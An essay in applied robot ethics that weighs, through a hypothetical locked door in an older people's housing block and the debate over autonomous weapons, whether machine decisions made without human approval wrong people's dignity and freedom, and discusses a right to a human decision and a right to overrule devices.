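# Robot decisions without a human in the loop, and what they do to freedom and dignity

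## What it means for a machine to decide about a person

Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics that studies the good and bad effects of robots on individuals and societies. One of its questions is whether machines that act on people without anyone approving the act can undermine those people's freedom and dignity. Examples include a car that brakes by itself, a building whose doors open only for some people, and a care robot that may or may not call an ambulance. The roboticist Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, includes both worries among the discussion questions of a university course. She also calls for procedures that spare people "actions they do not deserve" and ensure that they receive the responses they should. Devising such procedures requires some agreement on what a machine's decision is, what freedom and dignity are, and what a person can claim from a machine.

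### Robots, ambient systems and the loop

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the international standards body ISO, defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with powered parts and some autonomy that travels, handles objects or puts them in position. It defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". This definition of a robot therefore excludes an arm that an operator steers by remote control. It covers self-driving cars, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* points out, and very few robots have a human shape.

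An ambient system's sensors, software and motors are built into the doors, walls and furniture of a home, building or street rather than a separate body, and it responds to people who have asked for nothing. The idea goes back to "ambient intelligence", a vision the electronics company Philips proposed in 1999 and the European Union made the leading theme of its information-technology research for 2002 to 2006. Brey (2006), in *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, identifies two abilities such surroundings need: profiling, which adapts them to one person's habits, and context awareness, which adapts them to the situation. In a scenario he quotes, a camera recognises a young mother on her way in, and the house switches off the alarm, unlocks the front door and sets the lights to the brightness she likes, but the same equipment can also keep a door shut.

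Robots and ambient systems run the same cycle. Sensors measure something, software selects an action, a motor, bolt or siren carries it out, and the sensors measure again. A thermostat is the simplest household example. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace the phrase "human in the loop" to early diagrams of remotely controlled machinery, in which sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the actuators (the parts that move). An extension of the circuit included a person who could monitor, operate or reprogram the machine.

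A person can be in, on, or out of the loop when a machine decides. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms, which puts her *in the loop*. The same car picks a route around a traffic jam and follows it unless she overrides it, so she is *on the loop*. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for anyone to step in, and she is *out of the loop*.

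A request for approval and a ten-second chance to object can look almost the same on a screen, but silence has opposite effects. A driver who does nothing stays in her lane if the car needs her approval to change lanes, but lets the car go ahead if she only has a veto. Setting the emergency brake's sensitivity weeks in advance is a borderline case. Baum and Laux count this as an "anticipatory" way of being on the loop, provided that the person can inspect the results and revise the setting. The person does influence the braking, but "out of the loop" is the more accurate description, because what matters to whoever is in the car is that nobody can prevent the braking at the moment it happens.

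Wilson and colleagues think the loop is a poor picture of most automated decisions. A system that scores loan applications gathers information from many places and does not routinely send its result back to them. Doors and robots fit the picture better because they have a physical return path, but the objection still applies to their judgements of people, on which they get almost no feedback. A sensor on a bolt can detect whether the bolt has moved, and the software can correct it. No comparable signal shows whether the software was right to class the woman at the door as confused. If she rattles the handle, that fits annoyance just as well as confusion.

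She is also not "in the loop" in any useful sense, although the sensors measure her and the bolt stops her. The phrase refers to supervisors, and Wilson and colleagues remark that it is rarely applied to the people a decision is about.

Nothing in the cycle requires a mind. Baum and Laux use "decision" for whatever a process outputs. A door decides about a person in this sense because its output, not a human, determines what happens to her at that moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a strong notion of autonomy, the basis of responsibility and personhood, from a weak technical one that comes in degrees and concerns only independence from human control. Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Design for Human Autonomy*, give the robot vacuum cleaner as an example of merely functional autonomy. It can steer around chair legs without help, but it doesn't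 govern its own life.

Torras reports a long-running dispute over whether machines could decide in a thicker sense. Some argue that robots could make better moral decisions than humans, because jealousy, fear and emotional blackmail do not limit their rationality. Others argue that machines can never be moral agents and should not be given such decisions. The thin sense leaves this dispute open, but it is enough to raise the problem, because software that controls a lock can confine a person whether or not it is conscious. Goujon, in *Ambient Intelligence Technology*, observes that a system deciding without direct human supervision occupies a position of authority.

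### The locked door

In a hypothetical housing block for older people, an ambient system controls the front door and handles calls for help. At 2 a.m. a resident tries to go out, but the system classes her as confused and keeps the door locked. She presses the call button, and nobody comes because the system rates the call a false alarm.

The cycle has run twice. First, sensors registered the time and a person at the door, software used those readings to make a classification, which was only probable, and the bolt did not move. Then the button sent its signal, and the software made a second classification and sent no message to the staff. No human approved either step, and nobody with the power to stop it was watching.

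The resident is wronged in two ways that night. One is an *undeserved action*, something done to a person, such as stopping her, locking her in or reporting her, that nothing about her or her conduct warrants. "Deserve" usually suggests merit or guilt, but here it also has to cover what a person's situation warrants. Torras repeats a question from the roboticists Sharkey and Sharkey: if a child is about to run into heavy traffic and a robot could stop her, should it not do so? The child has done nothing blameworthy, but her situation warrants stopping her. If the resident knows where she is going, locking the door is undeserved because the classification is false. But an accurate classification does not by itself justify the action that the designers attached to it, so the lock may be undeserved even if she is confused. Her situation may instead warrant a member of staff coming down to talk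 to her.

A *withheld response* is a failure to yield, answer, open or help when the person has a claim to that response. If a front door stays shut at 2 a.m., a resident has grounds for complaint because they live there, but a stranger does not. Torras gives a more serious example, in which a robot fails to call an emergency service because it misreads a person's mood.

The locked door could be described as locking her in or as failing to open. "Locking her in" is the plainer description, because the system keeps the door locked because of something it has inferred about her. The unanswered call is a clear case of a withheld response. It can seem like something that merely didn't happen, for which nobody can be responsible in the way that somebody is responsible for a lock.

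That is a mistake, as the button shows. For a press to produce nothing, somebody must have chosen to route it through software instead of straight to a telephone. Somebody also chose the evidence that the software weighs, perhaps the hour and the number of times she has called before. Somebody set the threshold below which a call counts as false, much like the adjustable brake sensitivity that Baum and Laux describe. A higher threshold gives the staff a quieter night but leaves more real calls unanswered. And somebody decided that a call below the threshold would only be logged, when it could have triggered a voice asking her whether she is all right. The silence is therefore an output of the system like any other. Even a breakdown is only partly an exception, since somebody chose a system that cannot detect a cut wire, though nobody may have chosen to cut it.

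A machine's failure to respond when it should is harder to discover than an action the person did not deserve. A resident can report in the morning that the door would not open. If the machine wrongly dismisses a call for help, the only trace may be a record marked "false alarm".

### Freedom, dignity and privacy

Writers on this subject commonly start from Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, and positive freedom, being one's own master. These labels are easy to confuse. Brey defines them this way, but a few lines later connects positive freedom with control over the environment and negative freedom with control over one's own thoughts, which is nearly the reverse. Three things need names here, and plainer names would help.

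*No interference* is the simplest, and means that nobody blocks what a person is trying to do. The bolt interferes with the resident, and so would the car Brey imagines, which keeps its door shut when the driver has stopped in a no-parking zone.

*Personal autonomy* is a person's capacity and opportunity to govern her own life. Van de Poel and colleagues identify three elements: the ability to act on intentions, the freedom to choose without outside interference, and the responsibility that goes with being able to give reasons for one's choices. Locking a person in for one night takes away an opportunity but leaves her capacity intact. She can also lose autonomy without being confined, if she is surrounded by devices that infer her needs and gradually stops forming her own views and defers to the devices' inferences.

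*No domination* is harder to see because domination, in the republican tradition of political philosophy, means being subject to a power that can interfere with a person at will, whether or not it does. Suppose the front door opens for the resident every night of the year, but the company that runs it could change the setting tomorrow without asking her. Nobody has interfered with her, but she can go out only because the company allows it. Brey comes close to this idea when he writes that even an obedient device is in a way still our master if it can tell us what we want and what we should decide.

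The three views of freedom differ over the unanswered call. A person who cares only about interference will find no loss of freedom, because strictly speaking the silence obstructs nothing. Someone who cares about autonomy will find a loss, because an older woman who depends on help to carry out her plans loses control of her life when the help does not come. If she also cannot hold the operator accountable for the silence, she is at the operator's mercy.

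Dignity has two senses, and people often switch between them when arguing about robots. The first is a status that every person has simply by being a person, which no machine, illness or imprisonment can take away. The second is a quality of treatment, which may honour or insult that status. Locking someone in can damage their dignity only in the second sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts robots as problematic if they threaten human dignity or violate the Kantian requirement of respect for humanity. Philosophers use the term "recognition respect" for giving due weight, when deciding how to act, to the fact that the other is a person. Torras says robots should not touch people or impose behaviour on them without first informing and consulting them, since doing so reduces people to the status of machines.

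*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) includes degradation in its list of values at stake with robots, meaning that users might perceive the interaction as humiliating. That is worth knowing and designing against, but being insulted is different from feeling insulted. A resident who has forgotten the whole night by breakfast may still have been insulted, and another may feel humiliated by a machine that treated her properly.

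Privacy, too, has two senses. The familiar one is control of information, such as who learns that she was at the door at 2 a.m. and what they may do with it. Abbo and colleagues list continuous data collection under privacy, along with the way a robot's constant presence invades private spaces. The other sense is being able to make one's own choices without having to justify them to anybody. Calo (2015) connects the two in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, writing that legal debate about online privacy began with individuals' control over their information and has moved towards the control that information gives its holders over individuals. The door illustrates the difference, because its software could share its data with no one and erase everything at dawn, yet still use what it sensed about her to decide whether she could go for a walk.

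### Four views and what divides them

People who agree that something went wrong in the housing block can disagree about what it was. Four views stand out.

- A person has a claim to a decision by someone able to recognise her as a person, and no machine can meet that claim, however good its results.
- The wrong is a loss of freedom, and it lies in the bolt, in the gradual takeover of her choices or in the operator's unchecked power, not in the lack of a human mind behind them.
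- Good machine decisions can respect people and widen their freedom, for instance when a well-made door lets out a resident whom an anxious night porter would have kept in.
- The machine does not decide in any sense that matters morally, because the people who designed, bought and configured it do.

Much of the disagreement is about what she intends, wants, understands, feels or consents to at the time. How much of this would the door system have to get right to treat her properly, and can sensors provide that information? The absence of a human decision raises another question. If a porter would have been justified in keeping the door shut, is the same act wrong when nobody decides on it, or is it only harder to find the person who should answer for it? The views also lead to different remedies. A porter with a screen and a release button might have let her out, or might have glanced at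 the word "confused" and left the door shut.

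## The view that a person is owed a decision by someone who can recognise them

Suppose the door system in the housing block was right to keep the door shut, because the resident was confused and the night was freezing. A kind and competent porter would have done the same. On one view she was still wronged, because nobody who could recognise her as a person made the decision. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) reaches this conclusion about judges, doctors and citizens who leave serious decisions to artificial intelligence.

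### Recognition respect and moral weight

Her main argument runs as follows:

1. A person has a claim to recognition respect when someone makes a high-stakes decision about her.
2. To give her that respect, somebody has to bear the moral weight of the decision.
3. A machine cannot bear moral weight.
4. So when a machine decides and nobody else bears the weight, the person suffers a wrong, even if the decision is correct.

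The term "recognition respect" comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who distinguished two kinds of respect in 1977. Appraisal respect is esteem for a person's merits. Recognition respect does not depend on merit, and Susienka describes it as something people can claim simply because they are human moral agents. A judge can think very little of a defendant and still give him recognition respect. Recognition respect concerns how the judge decides, so a correct outcome does not guarantee it. If she reached the right sentence by tossing a coin, the fact that the defendant is a person played no part in her decision.

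In Susienka's sense, a person bears the moral weight of a decision when they endorse it for a particular individual, aware of what it will do to that individual's life. A doctor does not do this if he merely reads out a program's recommendation, or if he suppresses his own judgement because the program probably knows best. Susienka also expects the decision to affect whoever makes it, writing that settling the course of another person's life "ought not leave us cold".

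Susienka's objection differs from the better-known problem of the responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. She objects even when nothing has gone wrong, so a named manager who answers for errors would not satisfy her. Her argument also does not depend on whether people feel degraded by machine decisions, which is a question for experiments.

Susienka argues that machines cannot bear moral weight because they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the bodily vulnerability that makes compassion possible. She grants that many AI systems have a rudimentary agency, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. A porter, by contrast, knows what it would be like to stand behind a door that will not open. Susienka adds that even if a future machine could bear moral weight, it would still lack the obligations that a doctor has to a patient, and people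 would still have to ask whether they should pass those obligations on.

Her objection to statistics is a weaker part of her case. She objects that AI systems judge people by their postcodes or their parents' conduct, but she goes too far when she adds that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. Doctors use statistics about other patients to treat the one in front of them, and a porter who worries about an old woman at the door at 2 a.m. is generalising too. He can ask her where she is going, but so could a machine with a loudspeaker. The argument therefore depends on whether a machine can recognise anybody, which the use of statistics does not settle.

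Susienka accepts that a perfectly unbiased AI court would treat all defendants the same, and one could object that this amounts to treating them as equals. But she thinks defendants also have a claim to a judge who sees them as human beings of equal worth in a vulnerable position, and an AI court would not give them one.

Her argument covers only high-stakes decisions within an existing relationship of care or office, such as doctor and patient or judge and defendant. She sets aside self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, partly because people on the spot often cannot retake control in time. An emergency brake therefore falls outside her argument. She accepts that a machine's decision may sometimes be the best option all things considered, for instance where the alternative is a long delay, and that people with experience of biased courts may prefer an AI judge. She concludes that there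 is a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, an idea that the legal scholar Aziz Huq has also examined. She leaves the choice of cases to public deliberation, but expects them to concern liberty, health and relationships.

The resident's case fits these limits fairly well. The housing provider has taken on her care, the lock restricts her liberty, and a staff member could reach the door in a few minutes. It is harder to say whether the stakes of one night indoors are high enough.

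### What people lose by handing decisions over

Susienka's second argument concerns the people who stop deciding. A judge who has to sentence the man in front of her also has to ask whether the law is a good one. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society every statement of what the law requires is also a question about whether to follow it. A system that predicts the sentence from precedent could match the judge's every time without anyone having to ask whether the law is good.

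Susienka takes the rest of her argument from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies break down when citizens feel shut out and lose their sense of "effective responsibility". She fears a similar loss if AI systems infer what people want from their data and then act on their behalf. People would use their judgement less, become worse at it, and come to think they have little to contribute. In her view, living like that falls short of human dignity. In *AI-infused decisions*, de Groot (2019) makes the related claim that dignity is mutual, so anyone who withholds humane treatment from another person also diminishes her own dignity.

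This argument needs a different kind of support because the porter's loss builds up over years, while the wrong to the resident, if there is one, is complete in a single night. Susienka supports the argument by analogy with Dewey's politics rather than with measurements of what happens to judges or doctors. She concedes that the damage may be less acute in a one-off case and grows as the practice spreads.

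Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, a prize essay on autonomous weapons, objects to a similar claim about soldiers, arguing that whoever launches the weapon still makes a decision and can still be a moral agent, just as generals far from the battlefield can today. The same is true of the manager who bought the door system. But the manager decided once, perhaps years ago, and that decision replaced hundreds of smaller ones that porters used to make at the door, so the porters no longer get practice in making them.

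### Killing by a machine's choice

Susienka draws on an older dispute over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anybody approving each attack. Amanda Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) collects the main versions of the dignity argument from that dispute. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that nobody who wants to preserve morality, dignity, justice and law can accept an automated system deciding to take a human life. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took a similar view. He argued that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether force is necessary in that case. He also argued that the machine reduces its target to "an object that has to be destroyed", and that the target cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. Heyns added that the people in whose name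 the machine kills lose the chance to make a moral decision themselves, which anticipates Susienka's second argument.

A report for the Böll Foundation, which Sharkey discusses, divides such reasons into those concerning the killer's duty to base the act on human judgement and those concerning the target's right to appeal to a human being. Someone can exercise human judgement without giving the person affected a chance to appeal. For example, a commander might deliberate conscientiously and then launch a machine to which nobody can surrender. Similarly, a porter watching a camera could think carefully about the resident without giving her any way to speak to him.

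All this is supposed to be a wrong separate from the danger that a weapon will hit the wrong people. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) gives a case where that danger is small, a system that protects a ship against incoming strike aircraft. As such cases become easier to imagine, opponents rely more on objections that do not depend on what the technology can do, such as the claim that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. Rosert and Sauer (2019) recommend this approach in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. They warn that an argument about mistaken targets implies that attacking soldiers by machine is acceptable as long as civilians stay unharmed, and that engineers might one day answer it with better sensors.

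In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) tries to identify what is missing when a machine makes the choice. He starts from Thomas Nagel's principle that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at him "as a subject", even in war. An attacker who asks whether a man is a combatant, and spares him if he is not, already acknowledges his humanity. This is a kind of interpersonal relationship, even if it ends with one person killing the other. If a robot launches the attack, nobody seems to be on the attacking side of that relationship.

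By April 2018, some states in the UN talks on conventional weapons had adopted Heyns's reasoning, according to *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog. Heyns had applied that reasoning to the use of force in law enforcement as well as in war.

The argument about weapons is stronger than Susienka's in that lives are at stake, but weaker in that a soldier has no duty of care towards the enemy, whereas a doctor has one towards a patient. A housing provider that locks a resident in for a night has a duty of care, but the resident's life is not at stake. An unanswered call for help can involve both a duty of care and a risk to life.

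### Landmines and careless officials

A landmine also kills without anybody choosing its victim, a comparison Sparrow raises against his own argument. Similarly, an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is unlikely to know whom it will kill. If the people who use these weapons can still respect their enemies' humanity, it is unclear why an officer who launches a robot cannot. A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), concludes that the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, argues that supporters of a ban need a feature that all autonomous weapons and no other weapons have, and that always offends dignity. They have struggled to agree on one.

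Sparrow replies that the comparison can instead count against mines, since many people are already uneasy about them and may become more so. Haiden, though a critic of the dignity argument, also replies that earlier machines carried out human decisions, while an autonomous weapon may decide to kill in a situation that no operator foresaw.

A timer might lock one door for everybody at eleven, while another door locks because it classes a particular resident as confused. Like a mine, the timer makes no judgement about anyone. If only the classifying door insults her, the insult lies in being judged by something that cannot recognise her. Susienka's premises, however, count against both doors if the stakes are high, because nobody has endorsed locking this woman in tonight. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a feature unique to clever machines. A resident can complain without identifying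 such a feature, although a treaty that bans one class of weapons needs one.

The careless official is a harder case, such as a porter who keeps his eyes on his phone while refusing to open the door. *No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) raises the same problem about soldiers. Campaigners have proposed that nobody should take a life without truly understanding its value. Zając answers that very few soldiers in history, including good soldiers in just wars, have had that understanding, and that nobody could check whether they did. He argues that an enemy has a right to be treated in certain ways, which the laws of war already set out, but no right to be thought of in a particular way.

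Heyns's answer was that some humans lack an understanding of life's importance, but machines by their nature always lack it. That makes machines more reliably deficient, but it doesn't help a person facing a careless human. Susienka's argument handles this case better because it also condemns a judge who does not care, since he has failed in a duty to the defendant. However, it gives no preference to human decision-makers as such. An inattentive porter gives the resident no more recognition than the bolt does, although she can shout to get his attention.

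Zając also disputes an example from the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. They think most of us would object to sending a known sociopath into combat even if he obeyed every rule of war, because he could not act for the right reasons, and they say the same of a robot. Zając suspects that the objection comes from fear that the man will eventually break the rules. If we could be certain he wouldn't, we would want him to keep defending the country and merely wish he felt differently about it. This argument is persuasive about a soldier but less so about a judge or a doctor, because a sentence or a refusal of treatment is also something one person tells another, and the speaker's attitude is part of the message.

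Zając and Heyns use the word "arbitrary" in different senses. Zając argues that any process that reliably follows the laws of war must be sensitive to what those laws require, so it cannot be arbitrary. He is right if "arbitrary" means unconnected to good reasons. Heyns means that no person has considered those reasons in the particular case, and a reliable process can be arbitrary in that sense. This leaves the original question of whether it matters that no person has considered them.

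Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, ties dignity closely to basic human rights. Sharkey gives his tentative list of them:

- not to suffer severe humiliation or public contempt
- a minimum of freedom of action and decision
- support in severe need
- a minimum quality of life and relief from suffering
- not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends

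Birnbacher agrees that autonomous weapons can violate civilians' dignity, for example by making them live in dread, but ordinary missiles and drones can cause the same dread. He denies that a machine's power over life and death is demeaning in itself. His list also covers the resident's complaints in the housing block. The lock takes away her freedom of action, and the unanswered call denies her support when she may badly need it. Neither complaint depends on a machine being involved, since she could make both about a porter who locked her in and ignored the bell.

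Sharkey replies that each decision to leave a killing to a machine may offend the dignity of the person killed. She gives no reason for this claim, which is the point in dispute, and Lim (2019) warns in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. Susienka's account of moral weight offers a reason, which will convince people who already think that the way a decision is made can wrong someone even when its result does not. Sharkey opposes autonomous weapons but does not think dignity is the most compelling reason to ban them.

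Zając finds one dignity argument valid on its own terms, the argument from mercy. A human soldier can spare an enemy he has every right to kill, and a machine probably will not. In Zając's example, from near the end of the American Civil War, the Union general Ulysses Grant saw Confederate troops escaping towards a bridge and held back his artillery because he did not have the heart to use it. Grant's men then fought desperately for a week against the same troops. Because mercy in war puts other people's lives at risk, Zając concludes that its absence cannot justify a global ban.

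Mercy is usually less risky at a front door than in combat. A porter who bends the rule and lets the resident sit in the garden for ten minutes may risk nobody's life, so Zając's reason for discounting mercy is much weaker there. Haiden adds that a machine could offer some of what people hope for from mercy. A weapon could stop firing whenever someone drops his rifle, and surrendering to it might be safer than surrendering to soldiers who torture prisoners. But a programmed exception covers only the situations that somebody anticipated.

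### The machine or the people who deploy it

A robot with no moral agency cannot be disrespectful, so Sparrow considers treating the weapon as a tool. The relationship that matters would then be between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. Sparrow notes that the more a weapon's makers praise its capacity for complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that it simply carries out the officer's intention. But some weapons under development seem to have no agency at all, and it is plausible to describe those as tools.

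Sparrow's objection can still be made in another form, because sending a robot to kill people may itself express contempt for them. He compares it with mutilating a corpse, which causes the dead man no suffering but is a war crime because of the disrespect it expresses. What counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, and Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill. He takes this as evidence of a widespread belief that such killing treats people like vermin. Zając rejects the comparison because nobody offers vermin a chance to surrender or medical help when they are wounded. Sparrow admits that an argument from convention is weaker than many critics would like. If people became used to machines that kill, the argument would lose much of its force, although the underlying duty to respect an enemy's humanity would remain.

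Susienka also attributes the wrong to people. The judge or doctor who should have taken up the decision has not done so, and the machine has only produced an output. In the resident's case, the provider wronged her by arranging matters so that nobody would decide. Susienka requires somebody to endorse the judgement for this particular person. The manager could not do that in advance, even by thinking hard about what it is like to be old, confused and locked in before choosing the setting, because a manager asleep at home knows nothing of tonight's events. Sparrow's missile officer suggests that it is possible to respect people one cannot identify, but Susienka asks for more than that. Lawmakers also decide about strangers, but a court decides how the statute applies to each prisoner. People who think a carefully chosen rule is respectful enough will reject her argument here, even if they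 accept everything she says about machines.

Haiden thinks people are disturbed that something without consciousness kills someone who has it, and that the debate has misdescribed this. A sophisticated weapon might weigh human life more carefully than an exhausted soldier and accept its own destruction to avoid killing, but it would still feel nothing. Yet Haiden finds no argument showing that a dignified death always requires the killer to appreciate life. Heyns worried that easy killing would teach people to see their enemies as vermin. Haiden calls that speculative, and suggests counting and reviewing every death and making those who launch the weapons justify each one.

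Haiden takes the argument about expression more seriously and offers an analogy. A newspaper sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. She does the job earnestly, but the newspaper has in some sense wronged the pianist. Even so, he might welcome her because she is widely read and will help his career. Haiden concludes that autonomous weapons can undermine norms people care about without necessarily violating anyone's dignity. To settle whether they violate it, people first have to decide which acts express respect for conscious beings, and they may choose to change the norm.

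Defenders can reply in two ways. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, whom Haiden quotes, argue that the wrong lies in how targets are chosen. A system that cannot weigh a person's moral worth reduces that person to a statistic, whatever its users mean to express. The second reply, which Haiden does not consider, is that the pianist who welcomes the critic may be waiving a claim, and only someone who has a claim can waive it. Susienka's concession to people who prefer an AI judge fits this reading.

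A waiver counts for little if the alternatives are bad enough. Some defenders of autonomous weapons point out that civilians in a war zone might prefer these weapons to badly trained troops. Sparrow answers that the attacking army has forced this choice on them, so their preference does not amount to meaningful consent. An older woman is in a milder version of the same position if she accepts an automatic lock because her only alternative is a secure ward.

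### From a prison sentence to a blocked pavement

How serious must a decision be before a person can claim that a human should make it? In *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, Ulgen understands dignity as both a status and a standard of respectful treatment, and she lists student grades, online marketing, credit, bail and military targeting among the decisions that should concern us. When the Covid-19 pandemic kept students from sitting their exams, algorithms set grades from past performance and averages. Ulgen calls this "immoral and reckless" because it reduced individual students to statistics. A wrong grade can damage a life, but a list that runs from advertisements to killing is open to Birnbacher's objection that the charge of violating dignity loses its meaning when people apply it to everything they find immoral.

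Susienka's threshold avoids this for the most serious decisions. Her clearest case is a life sentence, because the judge has a duty to the defendant, there is time to think, and the decision takes away most of what the defendant could do with his life. She also gives the example of refusing to pay for a life-saving treatment. In both cases, the person affected can reasonably want to hear the decision from somebody who understands what it means.

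The locked door is an intermediate case. The argument is strong if the resident is locked in every night, because that amounts to confinement, but weaker for a single uneventful night, which may be a minor annoyance. The label "confused" also matters, because it denies her standing to decide for herself, and a porter who meant to act on it would owe her at least a conversation.

The call button raises a different problem, because nobody knows the stakes when she presses it. She may have dropped her glasses or be having a stroke. If humans decided only when the stakes were high, the software that dismissed her call would also be what sorted the calls. Sparrow finds the same flaw in robots meant to ask a human about difficult moral questions. If we cannot trust a machine's ethical judgements, he argues, we cannot trust it to notice when they are unreliable. It is safer to read Susienka's threshold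 as applying to kinds of decision, settled in advance, so that every call for help, however minor, reaches a person.

The stakes are low when a delivery robot stops across a pavement. It has no prior relationship with the pedestrian, the delay may last seconds, and she can usually walk around it. Nobody has to bear the moral weight of such a small obstruction, and she has no more claim to a human decision than she would if a badly parked van were in her way. If the robot traps a wheelchair user in the road, the stakes are as high as in a hospital, but she needs it to move at once, because she could be killed while waiting for a person to recognise her.

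## The view that the wrong is a loss of freedom

If a night porter controlled the front door of the housing block, knew the resident well and thought carefully each evening about whether to let her out, Susienka would have little to object to, because somebody who can recognise the resident would bear the weight of the decision. But the resident would still need permission to leave her own home. On the second view, that need for permission is the wrong, and it would be the same wrong if software controlled the door. People who hold this view object to the power over her, whether or not the holder of that power has a mind. Machines still matter to them because machines make such power cheap to install and hard to notice.

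### How people gain and lose control

The researchers who promoted ambient intelligence promised people more control over their surroundings. Brey finds this promise paradoxical, since people are supposed to gain control by giving it to machines. David Tennenhouse, a vice president at the chip maker Intel, thought the exchange worthwhile. He argued that a person surrounded by hundreds of networked computers would become a glorified input device if she had to stand between them and their environment. If the computers anticipated her needs and acted on them, she could attend to more important things.

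Brey agrees that people can gain control this way. Starting a stereo with a snap of the fingers takes less effort than using a row of buttons, and a system that identifies the user can give more useful information. The most ambitious systems do what a person wants before she has done anything, like a front door that unlocks as she comes up the path. These systems are also the riskiest, because they act on a guess about what she wants.

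Brey then describes four ways of losing control. The guess may be wrong, as when the door system mistakes a resident who wants some air for one who is lost. Or the device may do what she wants only after she corrects it, and going against a machine that supposedly understands her puts her under psychological pressure. Milon Gupta, whom Brey quotes, called it a relief that the things in one's home are dumb.

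The resident also loses control if the device serves somebody else. Brey imagines a bathroom mirror that tells a man he looks tired and offers him eight days in Hawaii for $900 if he accepts within ten minutes. A manufacturer may also program a device to refuse anything that could lead to a lawsuit, so a door that stays shut "for the resident's safety" may be protecting the provider. Finally, outsiders can use what the sensors record about the resident to control her.

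Defenders blame these losses on bad design. A well-designed system would almost always be right about what its users want, would let them correct it easily, and would keep outsiders away from its settings and records. Brey doubts that anyone will build such a system. People often do not know what they want, and their preferences change. Even if a machine learned to predict those preferences reliably, its reasoning might become too complicated to explain. A user whose house predicts that she wants two hundred bottles of Chardonnay, and who cannot find out why, has to distrust either the machine or herself, and in Brey's view she loses control either way.

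That conclusion is too strong, because a user who can say no does not need an explanation. She can cancel the wine without knowing why the machine chose it. Being able to correct a device therefore does more for her freedom than accurate guesses or clear reasons do, and the resident at the locked door lacks that ability.

Keeping outsiders away is possible in principle, but Brey thinks it unlikely, because companies are developing ambient intelligence partly to reach customers. He adds that people often do not own the devices they use. An office building may respond to the employer's needs before the employees', and a heating system that several people share has to use an average temperature. A shared front door is harder, because it can only be locked or unlocked.

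### Observation and steering in one system

Brey also worries about privacy. He cites four features of such surroundings identified by the computer scientist Marc Langheinrich: the computers are everywhere and out of sight, their sensors may pick up even stress and fear, and they can keep a nearly complete record of someone's past. Brey adds that they build a profile of each person and exchange data with one another.

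Better data protection would not be enough to solve this, because an ambient system cannot act for a person without observing her, and what it learns in order to help her also makes her easier to influence. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, compare a human salesperson with a robot. The human notices a customer's expression and adjusts the pitch. The robot could film her face with high-speed cameras and analyse everything she has posted publicly while it talks to her, and she would see no sign of it. A robot can also close its eyes and keep watching through cameras elsewhere in its body. In one experiment they cite, a robot that adapted its script to people's cultural background got them to help it for nearly 30% longer.

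Steering also affects what the system observes. If the door stays shut, the system records that the resident rattled the handle, but it can't record that she would have walked round the garden and come back, so it collects no evidence of its mistake. The system can also change her behaviour without locking a door. If she learns that the software discounts calls from people who press the button often, she has a reason to save her calls for emergencies, and she may wait too long.

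Helbing, Fanitabasi and colleagues (2021) see the same combination in plans for whole cities. In *Ethics of Smart Cities*, they criticise these plans for relying on profiling, targeting and the manipulation of behaviour. They quote a German "Smart City Charter" according to which behavioural data "can replace democracy as the social feedback system". Officials in such a city would learn what people want by watching what they do, but a resident kept in every night by a lock behaves much like one who prefers to stay in.

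### Technology paternalism and the last word

Designers often intend this kind of steering to help people. Paternalism is interference with people for their own good without their agreement. In *Technology paternalism*, Spiekermann and Pallas (2006) extended the idea to machines. They saw this as different from ordinary paternalism because the machine acts by itself and its programming may leave nobody able to overrule it. Nova (2008), in *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, highlights their example of a car that beeps at a driver who has not fastened her seat belt.

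A beep is a mild case, since the driver can put up with it and drive on. BigBrotherAwards' *Technology Paternalism* (2024), which gives one of the organisation's awards to the whole trend, criticises train doors that sound an alarm of more than 70 decibels before they close. The alarm startles passengers who are staying on the train, but it doesn't stop anyone from getting off. In an essay on technology that steers behaviour, Brey (2006) mentions accelerator pedals that stiffen above a certain speed, and a determined driver can push through the resistance. A car that refused to start until the driver had fastened her belt would give her no choice. Technology paternalism in the full sense begins when the user can no longer overrule the device.

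Spiekermann and Pallas propose a general "right for the last word", which would let a person overrule a machine even after it has acted, and even if it acted well. This right is compatible with a great deal of automation. They cite a proposal for a driver-assistance system that could carry out any manoeuvre by itself but would be explicitly designed to let the driver overrule it.

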